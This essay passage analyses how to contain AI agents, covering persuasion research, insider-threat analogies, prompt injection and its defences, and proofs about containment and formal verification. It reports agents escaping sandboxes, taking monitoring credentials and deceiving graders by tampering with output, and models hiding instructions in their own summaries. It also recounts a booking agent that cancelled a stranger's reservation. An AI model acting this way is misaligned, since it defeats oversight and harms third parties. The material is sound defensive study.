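The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Some came back for a second round after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

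In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the comparison group and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was a little over three times as effective.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar results, in which factual detail mattered more than personal tailoring or the size of the model, although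 one study found that tailored messages were much more persuasive.

None of this measures whether an employee would approve something the company forbids. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake and no particular reason to be suspicious. A reviewer, by contrast, has rules to follow and knows that the text comes from an agent, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. The effects also faded, with the AI's effect on opinion falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months and its effect on donations no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about elections but hardly matters for containment, because a reviewer has to be convinced only long enough to approve one request.

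In the study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the participant felt the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who approves an agent's requests by reading its explanations may be no better at noticing false claims. Experience could help, since *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. But reviewers would not learn this caution from an agent that is reliable until the one occasion when it matters.

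The throttling result suggests a simple precaution, limiting agents to a few sentences when they justify a request. This would probably make an agent about as dangerous as a very persuasive person, a threat companies already face. On this evidence, AI persuasion differs from human persuasion in degree. The bank's call-back rule also works against an AI, provided the company has decided beforehand which requests no argument can justify.

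### An insider without a career

Security specialists call harm done by someone who already has legitimate access an insider threat. Most employees could do their employer great damage, but few try. Technical controls are only part of the reason. Employers also check people before hiring them, dismiss or prosecute those who abuse their access, and count on some loyalty to colleagues or the organisation. These restraints are far from perfect. Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994 and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. Still, organisations rely on these restraints whenever they give new staff broad access.

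Screening seems to be the control that transfers best to an AI. An employer meets a candidate a few times, but a developer can put a model through thousands of invented situations, tempt it in each one and read its reasoning. Good results are hard to interpret, though. Babcock and colleagues predicted that an AI that knows about a test will probably try to pass it, even if it lacks the property being tested. Good behaviour in one setting also may not carry over to another. OpenAI's models could be far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

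Punishment is harder to adapt. In the standard account of deterrence, a person refrains from an offence when p × L > G, where p is the chance of being caught, L is the loss if caught and G is the gain. An AI agent has no salary, reputation or freedom to lose, and its run will end in any case, so it isn't clear what L would be. Developers can train a model not to repeat bad behaviour, but that changes later runs and may not deter the current one. The threat of deletion might deter a model that did care about its own survival, but such a model would also have a reason to lower p by hiding what it did, or to copy itself to another computer. Babcock and colleagues expected many such systems to want to copy themselves in this way.

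Alignment is the nearest thing an AI has to loyalty. Developers can shape a model's aims much more directly than an employer can shape a person's, but they can't yet confirm that they have succeeded. The results can be uneven. In Anthropic's tests, one of its models stopped attacking when it concluded that its target was real, but another did not.

An AI developer has some advantages over an employer guarding against insiders. It can watch an agent more closely than any employee would accept or the law would allow. It can also freeze the agent mid-task, examine its records and restart it from an earlier point. Technical controls for insiders, such as narrow permissions and complete logs, carry over unchanged, but two-person approval needs care. Banks and armies often require two people to approve a dangerous action, on the theory that two people are unlikely to be corrupt or mistaken in the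 same way. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, so the second approval should come from a person or at least a very different model.

Although the best-run systems may never have depended on loyalty, most companies do, because they could not operate if they treated every employee as a likely saboteur. Security engineers have plenty of experience with untrusted programs that have little access and with trusted people who have a lot, but an agent with an employee's access and none of an employee's reasons to behave is new.

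### Controls that AI helped to build

In July Olson pointed out that a sandbox is software written by people, sometimes with AI's help. The worry about who writes security software is much older than AI. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, so that it added a hidden entrance to other programs. The compiler would also make the same alteration to new versions of itself, and nobody could detect it by reading either program's source code. In 2024 a contributor who had helped maintain XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years turned out to have planted a hidden entrance in it. A Microsoft engineer discovered it because logging in to a machine was taking about half a second longer than it should.

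In these cases the possible saboteur was a person outside the sandbox. The mapping company leaves the agent out of its trusted computing base so that it doesn't have to trust the agent. But if the company asks the same model to write the network filter, it is trusting the model.

Ordinary mistakes can make a sandbox insecure, and they are more likely than sabotage. No public account of the 2026 incidents describes a model deliberately weakening its own sandbox while writing it. A model that overlooks a certain kind of flaw when it writes code may overlook it again when it reviews the code. An agent built on the same model may still find the flaw, because it may spend many hours looking for a way out while thousands of copies do the same. Its successor next year will probably be better at finding one.

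Developers still have good reasons to use AI for this work. OpenAI points out that its systems change quickly and that people open gaps by accident, for example when several unrelated changes combine over a few weeks. It recommends that companies continuously test their defences by having AI agents attack them. After the breach, OpenAI used its models to look for flaws in its most important infrastructure. It also ran an automatic reviewer over some of the July records and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

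When one AI reviews others, they may try to mislead it. During the July tests, some agents tried to deceive the automatic graders by tampering with their own output or printing misleading text, which is close to what security specialists call prompt injection. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records that graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Babcock and colleagues called for protecting such records in 2016, when they wrote that an AI should have no direct control over its own log files.

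OpenAI wants several overlapping controls for each security goal, and wants them to be independent. Suppose the mapping company has three controls, a filter, a set of rules on the package server and a monitor, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or once in a million. Now suppose that one model wrote all three, and that there is a 0.1% chance that it left the same weakness in each. The chance that everything fails is then

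0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The shared weakness looked ten times less likely than the failure of any single control, yet it makes the whole arrangement a thousand times weaker. A fourth control by the same model would barely change the total. Having people write one of the three, or using a model from another developer, would help much more if it removed the shared weakness. The real figure could also be worse than the calculation suggests, because an agent does not run into a shared weakness at random. It may be looking for one.

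Letting a model help build and inspect its own confinement is new, though the best response is Anderson's old one, which is to keep the mechanism small enough to check. If a person can read the part that decides what gets through, it matters less who wrote it. But as AI writes more of the company's code, the company will probably have fewer people who can read that part.

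## Deciding what an AI agent may do once it has legitimate access

An agent can do harm without escaping from anything. In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on a man, identified only as Andrew, who had asked an agent to book him into a gym class. According to Adevărul's *I-am cerut AI-ului să-mi facă o rezervare*, a Romanian summary of the ABC's report, he was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent found a way to book classes weeks or months further ahead than the gym allowed. Later Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked whether he could move up. The agent noticed that the gym's server did not check whose booking a member was cancelling. It tried cancelling the booking of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. When he asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't.

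CoSAI treats this case separately from the year's escapes because no isolation boundary could have prevented it while still letting the agent book a class. The agent needed a connection to the gym's server to make bookings, and it cancelled the stranger's booking over the same connection. A stronger virtual machine or a filter that permitted only the gym's address would still have let the cancellation through. The missing safeguard was a check on the individual request, to decide whether this member could cancel this booking.

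### Hardy's compiler and the gym's server

Programmers have known about the gym server's mistake since the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user named that file for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

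To fix this by making the compiler check the name first, the compiler's author would have to know about every sensitive file, including any that other people added later, and the check might block users who had good reasons to write to the system directory. Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not specify which to use when it opened a file.

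Tymshare's permissions depended on the identity of whoever was asking. A capability is an unforgeable token that grants one specific right, such as writing to one file. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name. The user would have had no token for the billing file, and the compiler's own token would have covered only the statistics.

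Many web services still work like Tymshare's compiler. In an email to a web standards list, Alan Karp describes a typical service that checks who the user is and then uses its own permission to act on whatever the user has named. Such a service needs permission for everything that any user might name. The gym's server seems to have worked this way, which made it a confused deputy. With capabilities, it would have given each member a long random code for each booking and required that code to cancel it. A 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the agent could not have guessed the stranger's.

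The gym didn't strictly need capabilities, though. An identity-based server could compare the booking's owner with the logged-in member and refuse the request if they differ. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* gives the standard name for a missing check like this, broken object-level authorization. The web-security foundation OWASP has ranked it first among API security risks since 2019.

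Capabilities are more useful when a program acts for several parties, as Hardy's compiler did. If Andrew's agent also had access to his employer's files, an identity check would show a server only that the agent had made a request, not which of them it was acting for. The security company Semgrep proposed capabilities for agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) because it expects agents to create enormous numbers of confused deputies. But an agent that holds tokens for both Andrew's files and his employer's can still use the wrong one.

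### Delegation that narrows at each step

An agent may pass part of its job to another agent. CoSAI wants each agent in such a chain to have its own identity, and authority no wider than that of whoever delegated the work. If A₀ is the set of things Andrew may do, A₁ the set for his agent and A₂ the set for the agent's helper, the rule is A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀. For the gym, the chain might look like this:

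| Who | Permitted actions | Which bookings | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew | Book, cancel | His own | The gym's booking window |
| Andrew's agent | Book, cancel | His own | Morning classes this week |
| Helper that compares classes | Read the timetable | None | Ends after ten minutes |

Nobody in this chain may cancel a stranger's booking, because Andrew may not. If the helper misbehaves, it can't cancel anything at all.

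These limits work only if something enforces them. The gym's server accepted a cancellation that Andrew had no right to make, so narrower limits on his agent would have changed nothing unless something checked them before the request went out. CoSAI proposes refusing a request if the next system in the chain cannot express the limits. Applied strictly, this rule would have kept Andrew's agent off the gym's server and many other services. Andrew could instead have run a small relay that kept his gym password from the agent and forwarded cancellations only for his own bookings. The gym would not have needed to cooperate, but someone has to write and maintain such a relay for every service.

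### Why a language model can't separate instructions from data

Andrew's agent cancelled the booking without being tricked, but agents are also easy to trick. Prompt injection is text in an AI system's input that the system wrongly treats as instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read, such as a web page. It cites a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an attacker's email make the assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. The assistant acted as a confused deputy, using the user's authority to carry out the attacker's instructions.

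Databases have had a similar problem. Suppose the gym's website looks up members by name. If the program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, the database may run part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by having the program send the command first, with a blank for the name, and then send the name separately. The database works out the command's structure before the name arrives, so it treats the text as a name whatever it contains. Some programmers still don't use this method, but it works whenever they do.

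A language model has no such blank. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page into one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens x₁ to xₜ the model computes the probability of each possible next token,

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

and every earlier token can affect the result. Developers do mark where each part begins, and they train models to ignore instructions that arrive in web pages. But the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and training produces a tendency, which a cleverly written page may overcome. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, conclude that no mechanism exists to give some tokens more privilege than others.

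An agent's own notes are not entirely safe either. When a task gets too long, the agent summarises its work and continues from the summary. According to Willison, OpenAI reported that it caught some models slipping instructions to themselves into these summaries during training.

Completely separating data from instructions would also make agents less useful. Andrew might ask his agent to renew his membership by following the steps in an email from the gym. The email is then both data and instructions, and whether the agent should obey a particular sentence in it depends on what Andrew meant.

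### Putting the decision outside the model

If the model can't reliably tell which instructions to follow, something else can decide which of its actions go ahead. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter that contains no AI. Suppose Andrew asks for a morning class that doesn't clash with his calendar. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the calendar and the timetable, finds a free morning and books the class. The second model reads the calendar and picks out the dates, but it has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against a policy. The policy could allow a cancellation only if the booking number came from Andrew's own account.

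An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation could still make the second model pick the wrong date, but it could not add a step to the program or change the policy. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The design doesn't suit requests such as Andrew saying "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the first model has to write a plan without seeing the email. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions, also controls the flow of information to rule out indirect injection.

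CaMeL would have protected the stranger at the gym only if someone had thought to write a policy about cancellations. The trouble started with Andrew's own question, and the first model could have answered it with a program that cancelled the top booking.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes more broadly that the software around a model should treat the model the way an operating system's kernel treats an untrusted user. The kernel enforces its rules even if someone has fooled the user. The paper compares prompt injection to attacks that get a computer to run data as code. Processors can stop those attacks by marking parts of memory as data only, but Pirch and colleagues know of no equally robust barrier inside a model, so they want checks outside it. They tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, mostly with the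 recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, easy to use | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very small core | 7 | 8 | 1 |

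Isolation did little to limit what NemoClaw could do with its legitimate access. Its sandbox stopped four of the five attacks aimed at the host system and the agent's own settings, but all five attacks that crossed from one user or add-on to another succeeded. In all four agents, one user could get at another user's data, and an attacker could have messages sent to outsiders. Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques would fix many of these weaknesses, though they consider some of what agents do insecure by design. IronClaw's score is partly due to its lacking features that some of the attacks target, which also makes it less useful.

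The third option is to have a person or another AI system judge each action. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users for approval before running a command. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic therefore built "auto mode", in which a classifier, a separate AI system, decides instead. In tests that Punto Informatico's *Auto mode di Claude Code* reports, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human approval blocked only 13.6%. The classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and unlike CaMeL's interpreter, it offers no guarantee, because it is also a model and can be wrong.

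### Is prompt injection "largely solved"?

The technology writer Martin Alderson traces this claim to a tweet by Boris Cherny, who leads development of Claude Code: "we have largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice". Cherny was more cautious at the launch of Claude Opus 5 in July, when he called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also said that the success rate of injections falls to "~0" when Anthropic combines the model with other defences (quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*). Those defences are auto mode and a detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs of an injection.

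Alderson objects that the chart attached to the tweet shows something less than a solution. It comes from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which give the attacker's chance of success in one attempt and within 15. The last column shows what a one-attempt figure of p would imply if attempts were independent, which is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵:

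| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Alderson estimates that an attacker would need about 500 attempts against Opus 5. This is close to the figure implied by a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts, which works out to about 0.13% per attempt and an even chance of success after about 515 attempts. But the card gives a one-attempt success rate of 0.2%, which would mean an even chance after about 346.

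The two results differ because the attempts are not independent, as the last column shows. If an attack has failed several times, the model probably resists it well. The effect is clearer in an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 99%.

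Very different situations can therefore produce the same average. Suppose Opus 5 were immune in 96.7% of scenarios and gave way to 6% of attempts in the other 3.3%. This would produce both published figures, 0.2% and 2.0%, but in the vulnerable scenarios an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 11 attempts. An attacker who exploited one of those scenarios through text on a page that 10,000 agents read could expect to hijack 600 of them. We cannot tell from the published figures whether the real situation is closer to this or to one where an even chance takes 515 attempts in every scenario.

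Benchmarks may also understate what a determined attacker can do. Chhabra and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their text to the defence succeeded half the time against eight defences.

Cherny's stronger claim is about Anthropic's products, where the evidence is better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. Willison reports that Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code in auto mode, and that none of its 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models. By the 3/N rule, 720 independent failures would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. But Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* points out that the company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario usually give the same result,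 N is closer to 72, and up to about 4% of scenarios could be vulnerable.

In late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode. He ran each version only five times, and it worked in three or four of those runs. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's point that this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model ran harmful code after misjudging its surroundings, not on an attacker's instructions. In a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude from doing so. Rehberger's result shows that an agent can be unsafe to leave unattended even with a figure of zero for prompt injection, though it doesn't refute that figure. He recommends running such agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no access to passwords.

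Alderson and Cherny are partly using different standards. Alderson wants a fix that works every time, as the database remedy does, and remarks that nobody would accept a database fix that worked 99.99% of the time. Cherny says "in practice", which is closer to how a bank thinks about fraud. OpenAI made the same comparison in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*). On the evidence so far, Cherny's claim is plausible for a casual attacker who gets a few attempts at one of Anthropic's own products. The tests are too small to support it against someone who can search for the vulnerable scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 20% shows that it does not hold across the industry.

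### Where access rules run out

Most of what went wrong at the gym raises old questions, such as whose booking a member may cancel and how far ahead a member may book. Programmers can answer these with rules that refer only to who is asking, the action, the thing it affects and some condition such as the date. A reference monitor can enforce these rules without containing any other information about gyms. CoSAI recommends binding every action to the same four elements.

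Suppose the gym's server had enforced every such rule. Andrew asks whether he can move up the waiting list. The agent could just answer the question. It could also email the people ahead of him and offer them money, or cancel his Thursday class because the gym gives priority to members with fewer bookings. Andrew may do all of these things himself, so his agent would have permission too. Bill Simpson-Young, who runs Australia's Gradient Institute, told the ABC that agents can choose methods their users never asked for or expected.

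Andrew could forbid each of these methods once he had thought of it, but no list of forbidden methods is equivalent to "do only what I would approve of". An access rule gives the same answer whenever its four inputs are the same. Those inputs are the same whether Andrew asked to cancel the Thursday class or the agent guessed that he wouldn't mind, so no rule based on them can allow one cancellation and block the other. Adding the condition "Andrew wants this" would require somebody or something to determine whether it is true. The agent could ask Andrew every time, but that stops working once he starts approving everything. A classifier could be used instead, but some of its guesses would be wrong.

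Access rules can still limit the harm from a wrong guess. They can cap an agent's spending or make it wait before doing anything permanent. If the gym's server had held each cancelled place for an hour, the agent could have restored the stranger's place when Andrew asked.

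## Whether mathematics can show that containment must fail or can be guaranteed

In January 2021 six researchers published what they presented as a proof that nobody can fully contain a sufficiently advanced AI. In May 2026 two others published a proof that containment software can enforce certain rules whatever an AI does. Both proofs appear to be correct. They don't contradict each other, because the first is about predicting what a program will do and the second is about blocking certain actions without predicting anything.

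### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds an exception. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but checking more numbers can't show that there isn't one.

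Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a procedure existed, we could write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program P and uses the procedure to check whether P stops when given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of the procedure's answer about it. The procedure is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

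### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Their argument goes as follows:

1. To contain an AI, we need a procedure that decides whether the AI's program R, given the state of the world D as input, will harm people. A controller then blocks R if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no.
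2. Take any program T and input I. We can write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops.
4. A procedure that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
5. A superintelligence could run any program, so no procedure can always decide whether it will cause harm.

For example, the mapping company's agent might write a program that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and deletes the weather records if it finds one. To determine whether this program will ever delete the records, someone would have to settle the conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

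### Testing the steps

Steps 2 to 4 are sound. They are a special case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge.)

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so after that many steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for real computers, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many for this to help in practice.

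CSER's main objection is to step 5. No procedure works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs, and often can. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

An example from the 2021 paper supports CSER's point about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the "busy beaver" problem of finding which simple machine of a given size does the most work before stopping. No general method exists, and they noted that about 40 machines with only five states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. But mathematicians have not been able to resolve at least one six-state machine, whose behaviour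 resembles a famous unsolved problem about numbers. A problem with no general solution can still have solvable cases, but they may get hard very quickly.

The mapping company can protect its weather records without predicting what its agent's programs will do. If the operating system refuses all requests from the agent to delete the records, they are safe from the Goldbach program whether or not it ever finds an exception. This is a better reply than the suggestion that an AI could avoid running arbitrary programs, which doesn't help the company because its agent writes and runs new programs all day.

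This reply targets step 1. The paper counts an AI as "containable" only if the controller blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. Let B be the set of harmful programs and A the set that the controller allows. This means A must contain every program outside B and no others. Safety requires only that A and B have no program in common, and a controller that allows nothing meets that requirement. The impossibility arises because the definition also requires the controller to allow every harmless program.

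The proof itself assumes containment. In step 2, T must do no harm while it runs, which the paper justifies by saying that a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof, is isolated from the external world. The paper also introduces its theorem by supposing an AI is already perfectly contained while experts decide whether to let it out. Despite the paper's title, its result is mainly about whether anyone can be certain that an AI is safe to release.

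In the published paper, Alfonseca and colleagues concede a point missing from the version they circulated in 2016. They accept that approximate solutions are possible, but say these leave, at best, a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. All of those errors can be refusals of harmless programs. A checker could look for a proof that a program is harmless, approve the program if it finds one within an hour, and refuse it otherwise. If its reasoning is correct, it never approves a harmful program, though it refuses many harmless ones. The time limit also answers a worry that Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, expressed in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, where he said the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". With the limit, nobody has to wait for a checker that might never finish.

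Linux already has a checker of this kind for eBPF, a feature that lets users run small programs inside the kernel. Before a program can run, the checker must establish that it will stop and use only permitted memory. Programmers often complain that the checker rejects harmless programs. It has also had bugs that let dangerous ones through, but these were engineering errors that no theorem made inevitable.

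### Two earlier impossibility results

Computer security has had similar theorems for fifty years. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied how an access matrix changes over time. For example, the owner of a file can give other people permission to read it, and they may be able to pass that permission on. The paper's "safety" question is whether any sequence of allowed commands could put a right in a cell of the matrix that did not already contain it.

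No algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. Harrison and colleagues proved this by building a matrix of access rights that works like a computer. Each user represents one memory cell, the user's rights over itself record the cell's contents, and the commands that change rights carry out the computation. A certain right leaks exactly when the computation reaches its final state, so such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

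They also showed that the question is decidable if every command makes only one change, such as adding one right or creating one user. In such a system, if a leak is possible at all, a sequence of at most

g × (s + 1) × (o + 1) + 1

commands leads up to it, where g is the number of kinds of right, s the number of users and o the number of objects, with users counted as objects too. The matrix for the mapping job has two kinds of right, three users and seven objects, which gives 2 × 4 × 8 + 1 = 65. A program could search for leaks that short. The figure is only a rough guide, because Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the paper's analysis of these systems, which had wrongly assumed that removing rights could never matter.

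Harrison and colleagues admitted that systems this simple were "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. But *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, notes that another group described a system that same year in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size. Even more simply, the mapping company can let nobody change permissions while the agent is running. The matrix then stays the same, so there are no future changes to check for safety.

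Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people trying to verify operating systems, who would just have to consider restricted cases. Neither the theorem nor a proof for a restricted case would have made much difference at OpenAI in July, because both apply only when the software enforces the access matrix correctly, and the package service did not.

The other precedent concerns viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that perfect detection is impossible with an argument much like Turing's. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program is a virus. Somebody could write a program that runs the detector on itself and then infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector is wrong whichever answer it gives. Cohen added that someone can build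 a detector for any given virus, but that every detector can be evaded by some virus. He suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses.

Antivirus companies have worked this way ever since. The problem is provably impossible to solve for general-purpose computers, but Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that it isn't hopeless, because people can redefine it and look for solutions that work well in practice. Apple did this with the iPhone, which normally runs only software that Apple has approved. The phone can therefore block a new virus without recognising it as one, although Apple's reviewers sometimes approve software they shouldn't.

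Virus detection is a less comforting precedent for AI than access control because people tolerate a steady number of missed viruses. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, though he thought it unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. His proof depends on the virus being able to run the detector, and he warned that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can stay below it. Developers therefore have good reason to keep their monitors out of an agent's reach. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

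### A proof that covers every possible output

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the suggestion of using formal verification, which checks software by mathematical proof. They replied that it works only for restricted programs with restricted inputs, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change would not be restricted in either way. This is a reasonable objection to verifying the AI, but it doesn't apply to verifying a small program that sits between the AI and the world.

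In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified a program of that kind, the agent framework, which is the software that carries out a model's actions. The proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action the framework accepts. The framework must obey its rules for every such action, so the proof holds whether or not the model is aligned, however capable it is, and even if someone has tricked it with prompt injection.

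The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with tools that check proofs about code automatically. One description of the framework states what the rules permit, and a more detailed one states how the framework processes each action. Dafny checks that the two descriptions start in matching states and that every step in the detailed one corresponds to a permitted step in the other, so no sequence of actions, however long, can break the rules. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python, the language it runs in.

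Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. Their version accepts four kinds of action and enforces three rules: the agent may read files only in its working folder, may use only approved tools, and must stop after a fixed number of steps.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran this automated process four times on two small agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny accepted every final proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. When they gave the resulting Python program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted ones.

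This is far less work than the roughly 20 person-years behind the seL4 proof, though seL4 is many times larger and more complicated than PocketFlow. Larger proofs may also come to require less work. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems asked to write verified code succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

### No file outside this folder

PocketFlow's file rule covers reading, but the same method works for writing. Suppose the mapping company wants to prove that its agent changes no file outside the folder /maps/. The framework accepts an action Write(path, text). If the path begins with "/maps/", the framework writes the file and adds the path to a list W. Otherwise it does nothing. The company has to prove that every path in W begins with "/maps/".

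- At the start W is empty, so the statement is true.
- Suppose it is true after n actions. If the next action is a write to a path that begins with "/maps/", W gains a path of the right kind. If it is any other action, W doesn't change. The statement is therefore still true after n + 1 actions.

By induction, the statement is true after any number of actions. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its paths. The proved rule holds across 30,000 runs as surely as in one, unlike a sandbox with a small chance of failure in each run.

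But the company wants to protect files, and its proof covers only the letters at the beginning of a path. Many systems let a path lead back up to the parent folder, and a link inside /maps/ can point to a file elsewhere. A path can therefore begin with "/maps/" and still lead to the payroll file. If the agent wrote to that path, the payroll file would change and the theorem would still be true. The rule for reading files that Moon and Varshney proved is also about how each path begins. To get the protection it wants, the company would have to work out each file's real location before checking it, and then either verify that step too or trust it.

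### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee assumes that everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the verified framework, and that the proof describes each of those effects. This is very difficult to achieve if the agent can use a command line, because a single command might change any file the virtual machine lets it change. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as good as the limits on the command line. It is therefore weakest for agents like the ones that broke out in July. Those agents would have had far fewer ways to attack the package service if they had only been able to pick package names from a list, but ExploitGym required them to run their own programs.

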